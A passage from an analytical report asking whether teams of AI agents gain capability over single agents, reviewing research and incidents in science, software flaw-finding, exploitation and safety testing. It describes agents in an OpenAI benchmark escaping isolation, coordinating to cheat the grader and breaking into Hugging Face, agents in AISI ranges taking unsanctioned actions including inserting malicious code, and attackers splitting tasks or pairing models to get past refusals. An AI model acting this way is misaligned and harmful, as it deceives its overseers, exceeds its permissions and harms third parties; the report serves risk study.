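Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who has done research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Anthropic's finding was new. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) that Mestre had worked on the system for four years, and that the Copenhagen team had often used Claude and given it important unpublished findings. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

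Anthropic denies that the conversations played any part. It said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, as The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article reprinted from The New York Times. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and told Hunt that a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

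The two explanations affect the value of teams differently. If Claude had learned of the Copenhagen work, every copy of the model would have had the same hint, and a single agent might have followed it up as well. If people guided the search, some of the credit belongs to them. Even by Anthropic's account, people chose the type of enzyme and the database, judged the 19 reports and did the laboratory work.

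The search also doesn't show that a team of agents can find things that people can't find on their own, because a small group of specialists had already found the pattern. The agents' advantage was speed and breadth. Comparing 21.5 hours with four years would exaggerate that advantage, because Mestre spent the four years studying the system as well as finding it.

### How many agents does a proof take?

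Teams have been more clearly successful in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that agents now solve several Erdős problems a month. These are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them open for decades. The paper adds that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can verify results fairly quickly.

Public figures for the number of agents vary widely. The first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents, and Anthropic's later reproduction used 1,000. OpenAI's researchers have run thousands in parallel on open problems. None of these figures comes with a single-agent comparison. The two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are also hard to compare fairly with each other, because the second team knew the first had succeeded.

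A large group of agents can also succeed without cooperating. If a program can check the proofs, a thousand agents that never communicate have a 63% chance of proving a theorem that one agent proves once in a thousand tries. Teamwork may therefore have contributed nothing to a large group's published success.

Readers also need to know how many problems the agents attempted. If two developers each publish five proofs, but one tried 500 open problems and the other tried only five, they have different kinds of systems.

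Lattimer and colleagues' experiment on ArXivMath is more informative because it gave cooperating and independent agents the same very hard problems, and the cooperating agents solved more of them. The problems had to be hard for the difference to show. On all 49 problems in the benchmark's June 2026 release, Anthropic found that Opus 5 averaged 90.8% alone and without tools, so a team could add at most about nine points.

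### Giving a discovery a baseline

Anthropic could test what teamwork added to the enzyme search by giving the same brief to 949 separate sessions that share no tasks, and comparing how many reports survive human review. It could also run one agent for the full 215.6 million tokens, starting a new context whenever the old one filled up. Neither test would be very expensive by current standards. In Vals AI's comparison, Opus 5.5's subagents reread a median of 224 million tokens while building one web application, at a total cost of $122. If Anthropic's count for the enzyme search also includes rereading, the search used about as many tokens as that one application.

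Each version would need several runs, because a single success is consistent with almost any success rate. Anthropic described only one search, in which the agents found the pattern. If the team found it in eight runs out of ten and the separate sessions found it in two, that would be good evidence that sharing tasks helps.

The repeat has become harder to run since the announcement, because an agent that searches the literature can now read about the enzyme system. The researchers would have to use a model trained before September 2026 and block newer publications. They could also pick a different enzyme system, discovered after the model's training ended, and see which arrangement finds it more often. This would test rediscovery, which is easier to score than discovery because the researchers know what the agents should find.

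## How much do teams gain in finding and exploiting software flaws?

Searching code for security flaws should suit a team at least as well as research does. A large program has thousands of places to look, agents can search different ones, and a test program can often confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it. Breaking into a network is harder to divide among agents, because each stage depends on the one before and defenders may notice the intruder. Researchers have run controlled experiments on finding flaws, but the best evidence on network break-ins comes from real incidents.

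### Forty-five agents and fifteen projects

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. Anthropic ran the team once with Claude Mythos Preview and once with Claude Opus 4.8.

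For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents the way it usually does when it scans open-source software. It assigned each agent a section of code to search, and the agents had no contact with each other. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview.

| | Team of 45 with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 0.10 million | 0.31 million |
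| Flaws in the projects' core code | about 133 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | about 0.20 million | 0.31 million |

The team found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents with about four times as many tokens, so it used about a third as many tokens per flaw. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, while the team could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core. Those areas may have been easier to search, perhaps because fewer people had checked them.

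Anthropic judges that the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw within the core code. By the rounded figures, the independent agents still used about 1.5 times as many tokens per flaw as the team, but they found only 21 flaws, which is a small count. Luck alone could easily have made it anything from 13 to 32, which would put their use between 0.20 and 0.50 million tokens per flaw. The last row also counts the team's entire token use against its core flaws, including the tokens it used elsewhere, so the team probably used fewer tokens per core flaw than the row shows. However, the token counts appear to cover only the text that the models wrote. If so, they leave out the tokens that 45 agents used to read the forum.

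The experiment therefore can't show how much the forum helped. Measuring that would require a second group of 45 agents with the same freedom to search anywhere and the same token budget, but no forum. Even then, the counts would depend on the arbiter, a model that may accept some false reports.

The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The same method suggests that the core code contained about 133 × 21 / 12, or 233, flaws that Mythos Preview could find. This is probably an underestimate, because both groups tend to find the easiest flaws first. More searching by either method would therefore have found more flaws, and the team was still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate.

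The choice of model made a large difference. The Opus 4.8 team found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview team.

Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Agents could achieve this by specialising and building their own tools. An agent that finds a mistake in one project can write a tool to look for the same mistake in the other 14, so the team builds the tool only once. But Anthropic points out that the agents in this experiment didn't depend on each other's work, so a flaw that one agent missed did no harm to the others. That makes flaw-finding an easy test of cooperation, and the experiment doesn't yet show that specialising lowered the cost.

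### The specialists of 2024

An attacker must exploit a flaw as well as find it. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a team could do both. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the people running the software don't know about, so they can't have protected themselves against it. The researchers used 14 real flaws in web software that were already public but were new to their model, GPT‑4, because they had been disclosed after its training data ended.

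The team's planner explored the website and chose what to try, and a manager assigned the work to six agents, most of which specialised in one kind of flaw. The manager could use what one agent had learned to give the next one more precise instructions. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries, twice as many as a single GPT‑4 agent. On one try, it succeeded 18% of the time, 4.3 times as often as the single agent.

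These percentages correspond to six flaws for the team against three, and 13 successful runs out of 70 against three. The team's lead in successful runs is convincing, but its lead in the number of different flaws could easily be due to chance. The team also kept succeeding on the same flaws. If all the flaws had been equally easy, an 18% chance of success per try would have led to success on 63% of them within five tries, instead of 42%.

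Extra computation probably explains little of the gain. A team run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 per run in earlier work for a single agent that had a description of the flaw. The specialists' knowledge explains more. Each had five or six documents on its subject, and some had special tools. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the specialists with one general hacking agent, the team's score within five tries fell by half, to the level of the single agent. When they kept the specialists but chose among them at random, the team exploited only one flaw.

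A single agent might be able to use the same documents and tools, as in Li's experiments with skills. Zhu and colleagues split the work partly because a single agent struggled to change course after an approach failed and long records overwhelmed it. Those problems matter less for models like Claude Opus 5, which could work through 10 million tokens on BrowseComp.

### Three tries or three colleagues?

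A more recent study, *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026), separates the effects of coordination from those of repetition. David and Gervais built 20 small programs, ten web services and ten written in C, each with one deliberate flaw. They tested five arrangements of agents with three models (GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), with and without access to the program's source code. A run counted as a success only if a checking program confirmed that the agent had exploited the right flaw. The costs per run in the table are calculated from the study's success rates and costs per success.

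| Arrangement | Success | Cost per run | Median time to a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 2.9 cents | 53 seconds |
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | 9.2 cents | 112 seconds |
| Peer team | 45.8% | 9.7 cents | 98 seconds |
| Lead agent with specialists | 36.7% | 4.2 cents | 111 seconds |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | 8.0 cents | 169 seconds |

The peer team of three communicating agents cost slightly more than the three independent agents but succeeded far less often.

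The coordinated teams were poorly designed, though. The single agent listed suspected flaws and tested them in order until one worked. In the peer team, the agents could only vote for the flaw they most suspected, and the team then tested at most two candidates. The team with a lead agent tested only the lead's first guess. Coordination led these teams to discard possibilities that a single agent would have tried. The result is a reason to avoid that kind of coordination, but it is weak evidence about teams like Anthropic's, whose agents could explore freely and share whatever they found.

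Running three independent agents instead of one helped more when the agents could not see the source code. The gain was 20.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 33.3) without the code and 6.7 points (0 to 15.0) with it. Someone attacking a company's private web service usually has no source code, so extra tries may be more useful to attackers than tests that provide the code suggest.

If every program were equally hard, at least one of three attempts with a 50.8% success rate would succeed 88% of the time, but the three agents tended to fail on the same difficult programs. Giving agents different scaffolds is one way to reduce this overlap. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, the best single scaffold solved 15 of 33 hacking challenges, and four scaffolds running the same model together solved 17. Several more attempts with the best scaffold might also have solved two more challenges.

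### Networks without a team test

A real intruder must usually get through several machines, each of which gives access to the next. Researchers test this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with hidden targets. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break and an industrial control system that takes seven. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with different token budgets.

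Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no levelling off. A team that makes more progress than a single agent on such a network may therefore have done so just by using more tokens. AISI varied the model and the budget but not the number of agents, so its tests don't measure what a team would add.

Later models have gone further. AISI reported that GPT‑5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from beginning to end. But AISI describes the simulated networks as small and undefended. An agent on an undefended network can take as long as it needs, so a team gains no advantage from working faster.

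Two studies come closer to answering the question. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) examines how the organisation of an attacking team affects its reliability under limits on tokens, time and the risk of detection. It leaves out defenders who react to the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes AI agents that defend the network while another agent attacks, but its experiments compare ways of arranging the defence, not single attackers with teams.

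An attacker can also benefit from another agent's work without belonging to a team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same system. A tester who resets each system between runs would miss this gain.

### A lead agent in an espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it labelled GTG‑1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a lead Claude agent that divided the work into smaller tasks, which Claude subagents carried out.

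The group behind the campaign could choose its own tools and evidently found a team of agents worthwhile, but it may not have chosen a team for its greater capability. Working in parallel saves time, and dividing the work also helped the group get harmful requests past Claude's safeguards, which is a separate danger from increased capability. A single agent might have been able to do the same tasks in sequence. The campaign is therefore good evidence that attackers use agent teams, but weak evidence that a team could do what its underlying model could not do alone.

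### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The strongest evidence that teamwork makes agents better at hacking comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some found a way to communicate, and a group of them broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on Sol.

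Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

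Most of the agents had started with tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat that would work on any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was graded.

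The board soon developed into something like an organisation. One agent created it and, as its budget ran low, passed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had done work traceable to this coordinator. The agents also adopted shared signals for pausing work, claiming a task or objecting to a plan.

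### Did the sharing help?

Sharing clearly helped in the break-in. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials on the public internet and posted them. Early the next day, it found a first weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and another agent reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then joined in, and that afternoon a different agent was the first to run commands on the company's servers. This closely resembles the case in which several discoveries are all necessary and each agent can build on the others' finds. A single agent might have made all the discoveries with enough time, but the agent that found the credentials did not have to make the rest alone.

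Wijk and colleagues make a stronger claim about the agents' earlier work on cheating the test. They judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Two features of the work support this view. Agents wanted to know what happened after they submitted an answer, but submitting ended an agent's run, so only other agents could use the information. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and the rest learned from the results. A lone agent would have to risk its only task on such experiments, however large its budget.

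This advantage came partly from how OpenAI set up the test. An attacker who controls one agent could get much of the same benefit by restarting it after a failed experiment and letting it keep its notes.

OpenAI similarly concludes that sharing let the agents pool computing power as well as findings, "amplifying their capabilities well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". But pooling computing power gives agents more computation, which a single agent with a much larger budget could also use. The agent that handed its work to a successor used pooling to get around its own budget limit. The agents that drove the incident also used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, so the most active agents were unusual even before they joined the group.

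The agents that never found the board can't serve as a control group. Agents usually found it while looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it differed from the rest. A fair comparison would have to give identical agents the same tasks and let only some of them communicate.

The incident also showed drawbacks of teamwork. The coordinator complained of duplicated effort, and one group of agents kept blocking another's work and ignored its requests to pause. The largest waste came from a shared mistake. Most of the agents already had the correct flags by a shortcut, but they assumed the grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Some agents continued for days on this assumption. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and had read the same paper about the benchmark, which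 made it harder for them to correct one another.

Because the records were so long, the investigators relied on GPT‑5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. Those agents made errors, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the attackers were. The dates and message counts are more reliable than the judgement about what one agent could have done.

### Accounts left for the next agent

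AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another incident that came to light that month. It covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges with seven models, in which the agents had access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT‑5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

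Agents in separate runs also shared work. One left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

Reusing an account saves a little time but probably adds little to what an agent can do. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Anderson counts the episode among three recent incidents that were "importantly multi-agent", but that description fits the Hugging Face attack much better. The AISI runs do show that a test designed for isolated agents can become a test of cooperating ones if later agents can find what earlier ones left behind.

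### Racing the defenders

Anderson accepts that Anthropic's team and its independent agents found similar numbers of flaws per token, but argues that coordination will help more in real attacks, for two reasons. A flaw in code usually sits in one place, so an agent searching there can find it alone, whereas an attack may require someone to connect findings from different places. A team can also do more before defenders respond, while a search for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program has no such time limit.

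The Hugging Face attack supports the first reason, since different agents made the discoveries on which it depended. Whether the second holds depends on how defenders detect an attack. Suppose that a break-in takes one agent ten hours, and that a fifth of the work must happen in sequence. By Amdahl's law, ten agents need at least 2.8 hours. If defenders discover intruders after four hours on average, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, the single agent finishes undetected with probability

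e^(−10/4) = 8%

and the team with probability

e^(−2.8/4) = 50%

The team's speed makes it six times as likely to succeed.

This assumes that the risk of detection depends only on time. Defenders also notice unusual activity, and ten agents produce up to ten times as much of it per hour. If the risk depends entirely on the amount of activity, the team's chance falls back to 8%, because it has to do the same ten hours of work as the single agent. Messages and duplicated effort would lower it further. The team regains its advantage once an alert has gone off, because if defenders then need an hour to act, a single agent can do one more hour of work and ten agents can do up to ten.

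OpenAI's timeline contains examples of both effects. On July 4, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal services by overloading it. A few agents working quietly might not have caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the service, which wiped an earlier version of the message board, although the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been using it for. The agents had set up a new board by July 8.

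In the attack on Hugging Face, agents then went from finding credentials to running commands on the company's servers in a little over a day, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The incident shows how fast a large group can move, but a slower attacker might also have had enough time. Hugging Face did not disclose the intrusion until July 16, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on July 19.

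Speed would matter more against defenders who respond quickly. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false. The company also monitors all tool use by its Astra-class models, which it thinks may have "cyber-critical" capabilities. In 30 minutes, a single agent would have time for only a few steps, while a team could attack many machines at once. Both would have much less time if a company stopped suspicious activity automatically.

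The experiments on teams give little reason to assume a particular speed-up. In David and Gervais's tests, the single agent reached its first confirmed flaw in about half the time of the quickest team. But the programs tested were so small that there was little work to divide, and the teams' median time includes some harder flaws that the single agent never exploited. Large networks offer more parallel work, because agents can examine different machines at the same time, but finding a way in may still have to be done step by step.

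Defenders can use teams too, and they can start before an attack. Anthropic's agents found 266 flaws that developers could repair before anyone exploited them. Once an attack begins, the result depends on the two sides' relative speed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has most of what is needed to measure this. It places AI defenders in different ways on simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines and records how many minutes the attacker takes to capture its first target. Running the same defences against one attacking agent and then against a team with the same token budget would test Anderson's argument directly.

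## Can models that each pass a safety test be dangerous in combination?

Most of the teams described so far were copies of one model, which share the same abilities and refuse the same requests. Different models can complement each other, because one may have abilities that another lacks or accept requests that another refuses. The same is true of the tools and ready-made procedures people add to an agent. How well safety tests of the parts predict the safety of the whole depends largely on why each part passed.

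### Inability and refusal

A model can pass a test for a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to use it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, passed because they lacked the ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained them for misuse to see how dangerous they could become. On average they still scored below OpenAI's o3 model, and their cybersecurity skills remained well below the level that OpenAI classes as "High". Training for misuse makes refusals unlikely, so the scores probably show what the models could do.

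In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked Claude 3 Opus for hacking scripts. It passed by refusing at least 96% of the time.

Adding another model affects the two cases differently.

| | The model lacks an ability | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| What another model can add | The missing ability | Willingness to do the refused part |
| How capable the combination can be | Possibly more capable than any member | Usually no more capable than the refusing model would be without its refusals |
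| When the combination still fails | Every member lacks the same essential ability | The refused part is too hard for the willing models |

A developer can estimate how dangerous its model would be without refusals by testing a version that doesn't refuse. It can't use a similar shortcut for an ability the model lacks, because it would need to know which other models, tools or people could supply that ability.

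### Two models that were safe alone

Researchers had already argued that a censored model can be led through a harmful task if the task is split into harmless pieces. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the first clear demonstration that several models, each judged safe, can be misused together. They paired a leading model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker open model that mostly complies. They reasoned that many harmful tasks have a hard part that looks innocent and an easy part that doesn't. The leading model does the hard part and the weaker model does the easy part, so the leading model never produces anything forbidden.

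One test asked for working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open model Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Jones and colleagues also had each model do every part of the divided task itself, which hardly helped, so the gain came from combining models rather than from dividing the work. When they failed alone, the Claude models had nearly always refused, while the open models had usually tried but written poor code.

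The jump from 3% to 43% was the largest on this task. With the smaller Llama 2 13B as its partner, Claude 3 Opus reached only 4%, because the weaker model could not do its own part. Opus reached 50% with Mistral 7B, another open model, but Mistral 7B was hardly safe to begin with, since it succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone. On a separate set of hacking scripts, the best pair reached 22%, compared with 11% for its better member alone.

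Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as either partner improves, but their evidence is stronger for improvements to the weaker partner. Llama 2 70B, the weaker partner, scored 39% when paired with the smallest Claude 3 model and 43% with the largest, a difference that chance could explain.

The test has other limits. A Claude model wrote the tasks and GPT‑4 judged the answers, so no security expert confirmed that the programs worked as intended. The researchers made only a limited effort to trick the leading models out of refusing, so combining models may not have been the easiest route to misuse. All the models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

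Later work supports the basic finding. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a safeguarded model's harmless answers to close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between an open model and an unrestricted leading one. The open model improved considerably but was still not a substitute for the leading model.

### Splitting the task within one model

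Splitting a harmful task into parts can also get around a model's refusals, even without a second model that is more willing to help. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gave seven agents harmful tasks either whole or as a series of parts that each looked harmless. All seven refused less often when the task was split, and they completed between 25 and 76 percentage points more of the intermediate steps. When they still failed, it was usually because they couldn't operate the services involved, not because they refused. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also relied on dividing the work to get past Claude's safeguards.

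Teams routinely divide tasks, so a team's design can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested GPT‑5.4 on 100 harmful web-browser tasks. Alone, the model refused 93 of them at the planning stage and completed none. In one team layout it refused only 61 at that stage, and in another it refused all 100. The team that refused least completed three tasks and took some harmful action in 25 others without finishing them. In a different test, which used a computer desktop, simple delegation raised the completion rate from 11.4% to 15.9%. Layout affected how often the model refused much more than how much harm it did.

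Splitting a task among agents can also change a safety score by changing the question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A scaffold that broke each question into pieces for separate subagents lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra bad answer in every 14. Two other scaffolds, one with several agents, lowered it by only 0.8 points each.

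Much of the cause seems to be that many of the questions were multiple choice and the splitting step usually left out the answer options, so the subagents were in effect answering a different question. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had options before the split, but at most five of the pieces sent to any one subagent position still did.

The effect also varied by model. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A safety score measured on a model alone may therefore not hold once a scaffold rewrites the questions. None of these benchmarks measures dangerous abilities, so the result doesn't show that a team is more dangerous than its model.

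### Skills that are harmless alone

People often download ready-made skills for their agents, and these can include tools as well as written procedures. Marketplaces and security tools usually check each skill separately. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do harm with skills that pass such checks.

In one set of 150 cases, one skill could find something, such as a file or a device, and another could act on it. A run counted as harmful only if the agent used the acting skill on what the finding skill had found. This happened in none of the runs with only the finding skill, 1.4% of runs with only the acting skill, and 33.6% of runs with both, although the instructions did not tell the agent to connect the two skills.

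A second set of tests measured whether the agent would refuse to install a harmful skill. It installed the skill in 1.1% of runs when it judged the request without help, but in 83.9% when a review skill had first endorsed the installation. The endorsement persuaded the agent that the installation was legitimate without adding to its abilities.

The averages hide very large differences between models. The table shows the five models that took both tests.

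| Model | Harm from joining two skills | Harmful installation after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax‑M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% |

Among the four other models that took only the skill-joining test, the rate ranged from 25.5% for GLM‑5.1 to 91.5% for DeepSeek‑V4. Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect record on joining skills and the worst possible record on endorsements, so resistance to one kind of combination is a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

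A low rate could mean that a model failed to recognise how the skills could be combined, or that it recognised this and refused. *Runaway Reaction* (2026), a similar study of five models, attributes most of the variation to how well models understand and connect skills, and notes that safety training sometimes interrupts them. Xie and colleagues' results suggest refusal, at least for the two Claude models and GPT‑5.4, which still caused harm in fewer than 5% of runs when the researchers told the agents exactly which skills to use together. The distinction matters because a model that only missed the connection may find it after an upgrade.

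A third set of tests produced weaker evidence. Agents approved risky requests 15.7% of the time when given unrelated background material and 34.0% of the time after a skill gave favourable advice that did not authorise the requests. Agents often made the mistake even without the advice, so the extra skill made an existing problem worse.

All these tests took place in simulated environments with no real consequences. The researchers also chose skills that would be harmful together, so the tests show that such pairs exist but not how often people install them.

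### Planning, prediction and synthesis

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that combining narrow systems could produce a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. Many systems are fairly safe because of limits such as working in only one field, planning only one step ahead or forgetting what they did earlier. A group can overcome one member's limit if another member doesn't share it.

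The report gives an example from chemistry, in which one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises new chemicals. Together, they could propose a compound, make it, test it and use the result to choose the next one. This loop might design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of the three could manage alone.

The report supports the idea with an analogy from reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and error. One program, the actor, chooses actions based only on the immediate reward. Another, the critic, only estimates how promising each situation is. Together they can learn to plan for the long term. The analogy shows that the principle can work, but an actor and a critic train together over many attempts, whereas people would combine the three chemistry systems after their training. The failures in *CooperBench* are a reason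 to doubt that systems that have never worked together would exchange results reliably.

Beyond such examples, the evidence is thin. In that report, only the section on emergent abilities and goals has no case study. The contributors knew of swarms of simple robots that build structures together, but they knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that testing models individually may give disproportionately low estimates of risk. They cite a study in which a group of open models outperformed single specialised models on various tasks, but that is evidence of higher scores, not of new dangerous abilities.

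A controlled test of the chemistry argument would need to compare a team of three agents with a single agent that has the same tools. If the planner is a capable general model, it could act as that single agent and use the other two systems as ordinary tools. Researchers could give the team and the single agent the same harmless design problem. If the single agent did equally well, testing it with its tools would reveal the danger, and testing the team would be unnecessary. If only the team succeeded, that would be the evidence the argument now lacks.

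### When safe parts make a safe whole

Models that are each below a danger threshold can exceed it in combination. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with a very small example. If a forbidden outcome requires abilities *a* and *b*, an agent with only *a* and an agent with only *b* can reach it together, though neither can alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new.

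*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves that no list of approved agents can be right about every pair if any agents on the list may be combined. Suppose two senders each send a different code word, and two receivers each run a dangerous program only when they get a different one of those words. All four agents are harmless alone, and each sender is harmless with the receiver that expects the other word. A list that allows every harmless pair must therefore include all four agents, which means it also allows the two dangerous pairs.

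The paper notes that a monitor able to read every agent's messages would face much the same problem as a monitor of one agent. But the agents may belong to different companies, each of which sees only its own part of the messages.

These proofs show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often this happens. Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but none of the records concerned a forbidden outcome.

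The same mathematics also shows when a combination of individually safe models is safe. The combination is safe if its members' pooled abilities lack at least one ability from every minimal set that is enough for the dangerous outcome. A set is minimal if it would no longer be enough with any one ability removed.

Suppose there are two ways to break into the online shop unnoticed. An intruder can either find a fault and write a program to exploit it, or get hold of a password. Both routes also require avoiding the alarm. One model can find faults, and another can write the program and obtain the password, but together they fail because neither can avoid the alarm. Adding a third model that can avoid the alarm completes both routes, even if that model can do nothing else.

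If the list omits a route, the rule can make an unsafe combination look safe. Spera shows that working out the full list can be very hard for a large system, even when all the dependencies are known. A missing ability may also come from a person, a website or a model released later. For this reason, Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

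Ability is also a matter of degree, so two models that each fall below a danger threshold may exceed it together. Suppose the threshold is exploiting 50% of the faults in a test set, and each model exploits 40%. If they exploit the same faults, their combined total is still 40%, but if they exploit different ones, it is 80%. The pair stays below the threshold only if both models exploit the same faults in more than 30% of the test set, and working together doesn't let them exploit enough new ones to reach 50%. A tester can calculate the overlap from the models' separate results, but has to run them together to find out whether they exploit new faults.

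A combination also fails if one essential step is too hard for the willing models and so plainly harmful that the capable ones refuse it. This protection weakens as open models improve. Replacing Llama 2 13B with the larger Llama 2 70B raised the success rate of its combination with Claude 3 Opus from 4% to 43%.

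## What do existing risk thresholds measure?

Whether a dangerous team of models would set off any safeguards depends on what developers and regulators measure. Anyone who sets a capability threshold has to define it in words, decide what to test, and choose the budget and scaffold for the test. These choices don't always match. A company may define a threshold by what a group of experts could achieve with its model, but test the model for two hours with a million tokens.

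"Threshold" can also mean a score on a single test. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for many of its tests, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability level described in the written definition. Anthropic calls such a score a benchmark of notable capability. A model can pass several of these scores without the developer concluding that it has crossed the capability threshold.

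The table covers three company frameworks (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework) and two laws (the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act).

| Threshold | What the words refer to | What testers examine | Budget and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | What a well-resourced group of people could do with the model | One model at a time, mainly on biological prediction and design | 1–2 million tokens and 2–24 hours per attempt |
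| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or a dramatic rise in the pace of progress | Staff experience, productivity measures and a capability index | Whatever staff use in their daily work |
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | A model that attacks well-protected systems without human help | Benchmarks, outside tests and supervised attacks on real software | Up to 64 subagents in the supervised attacks, for 12 to 41 hours |
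| OpenAI: Critical biology | Helping an expert create a new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle alone | One model, on four prediction tasks | Data and standard analysis tools |
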